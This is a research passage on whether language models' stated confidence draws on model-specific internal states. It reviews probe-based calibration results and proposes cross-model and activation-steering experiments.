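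Still, an explanation based only on the question's text is not established either. Ashuach and colleagues found a small amount of privileged knowledge about factual questions in ordinary models, and a student could be using similar information. Xi and colleagues compared the student with a classifier that uses trace length, signs of hesitation, token probabilities and the original stated confidence. The classifier's out-of-domain ECE was much higher, at 0.332, but its features are crude and none of them describes what the question is about.

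To settle this, researchers could train a second model from another family on the same questions, responses and confidence numbers, then have both models predict whether the first will be right. If the first model predicted this better than the second on questions where their own success differs, its stated confidence would depend on something particular to that model. Researchers could also push the first model's states along the probe's direction while keeping the text fixed. If its stated confidence changed more than it did under random pushes, that confidence would depend on the state the probe reads, and not only on the text.

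Both tests would also be worth running on R1-Distill models, because factual recall is a favourable case. On MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe for Xi and colleagues' models still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched the models' accuracy. A student trained to repeat those probabilities would probably need new labels before its stated confidence could be trusted in mathematics.
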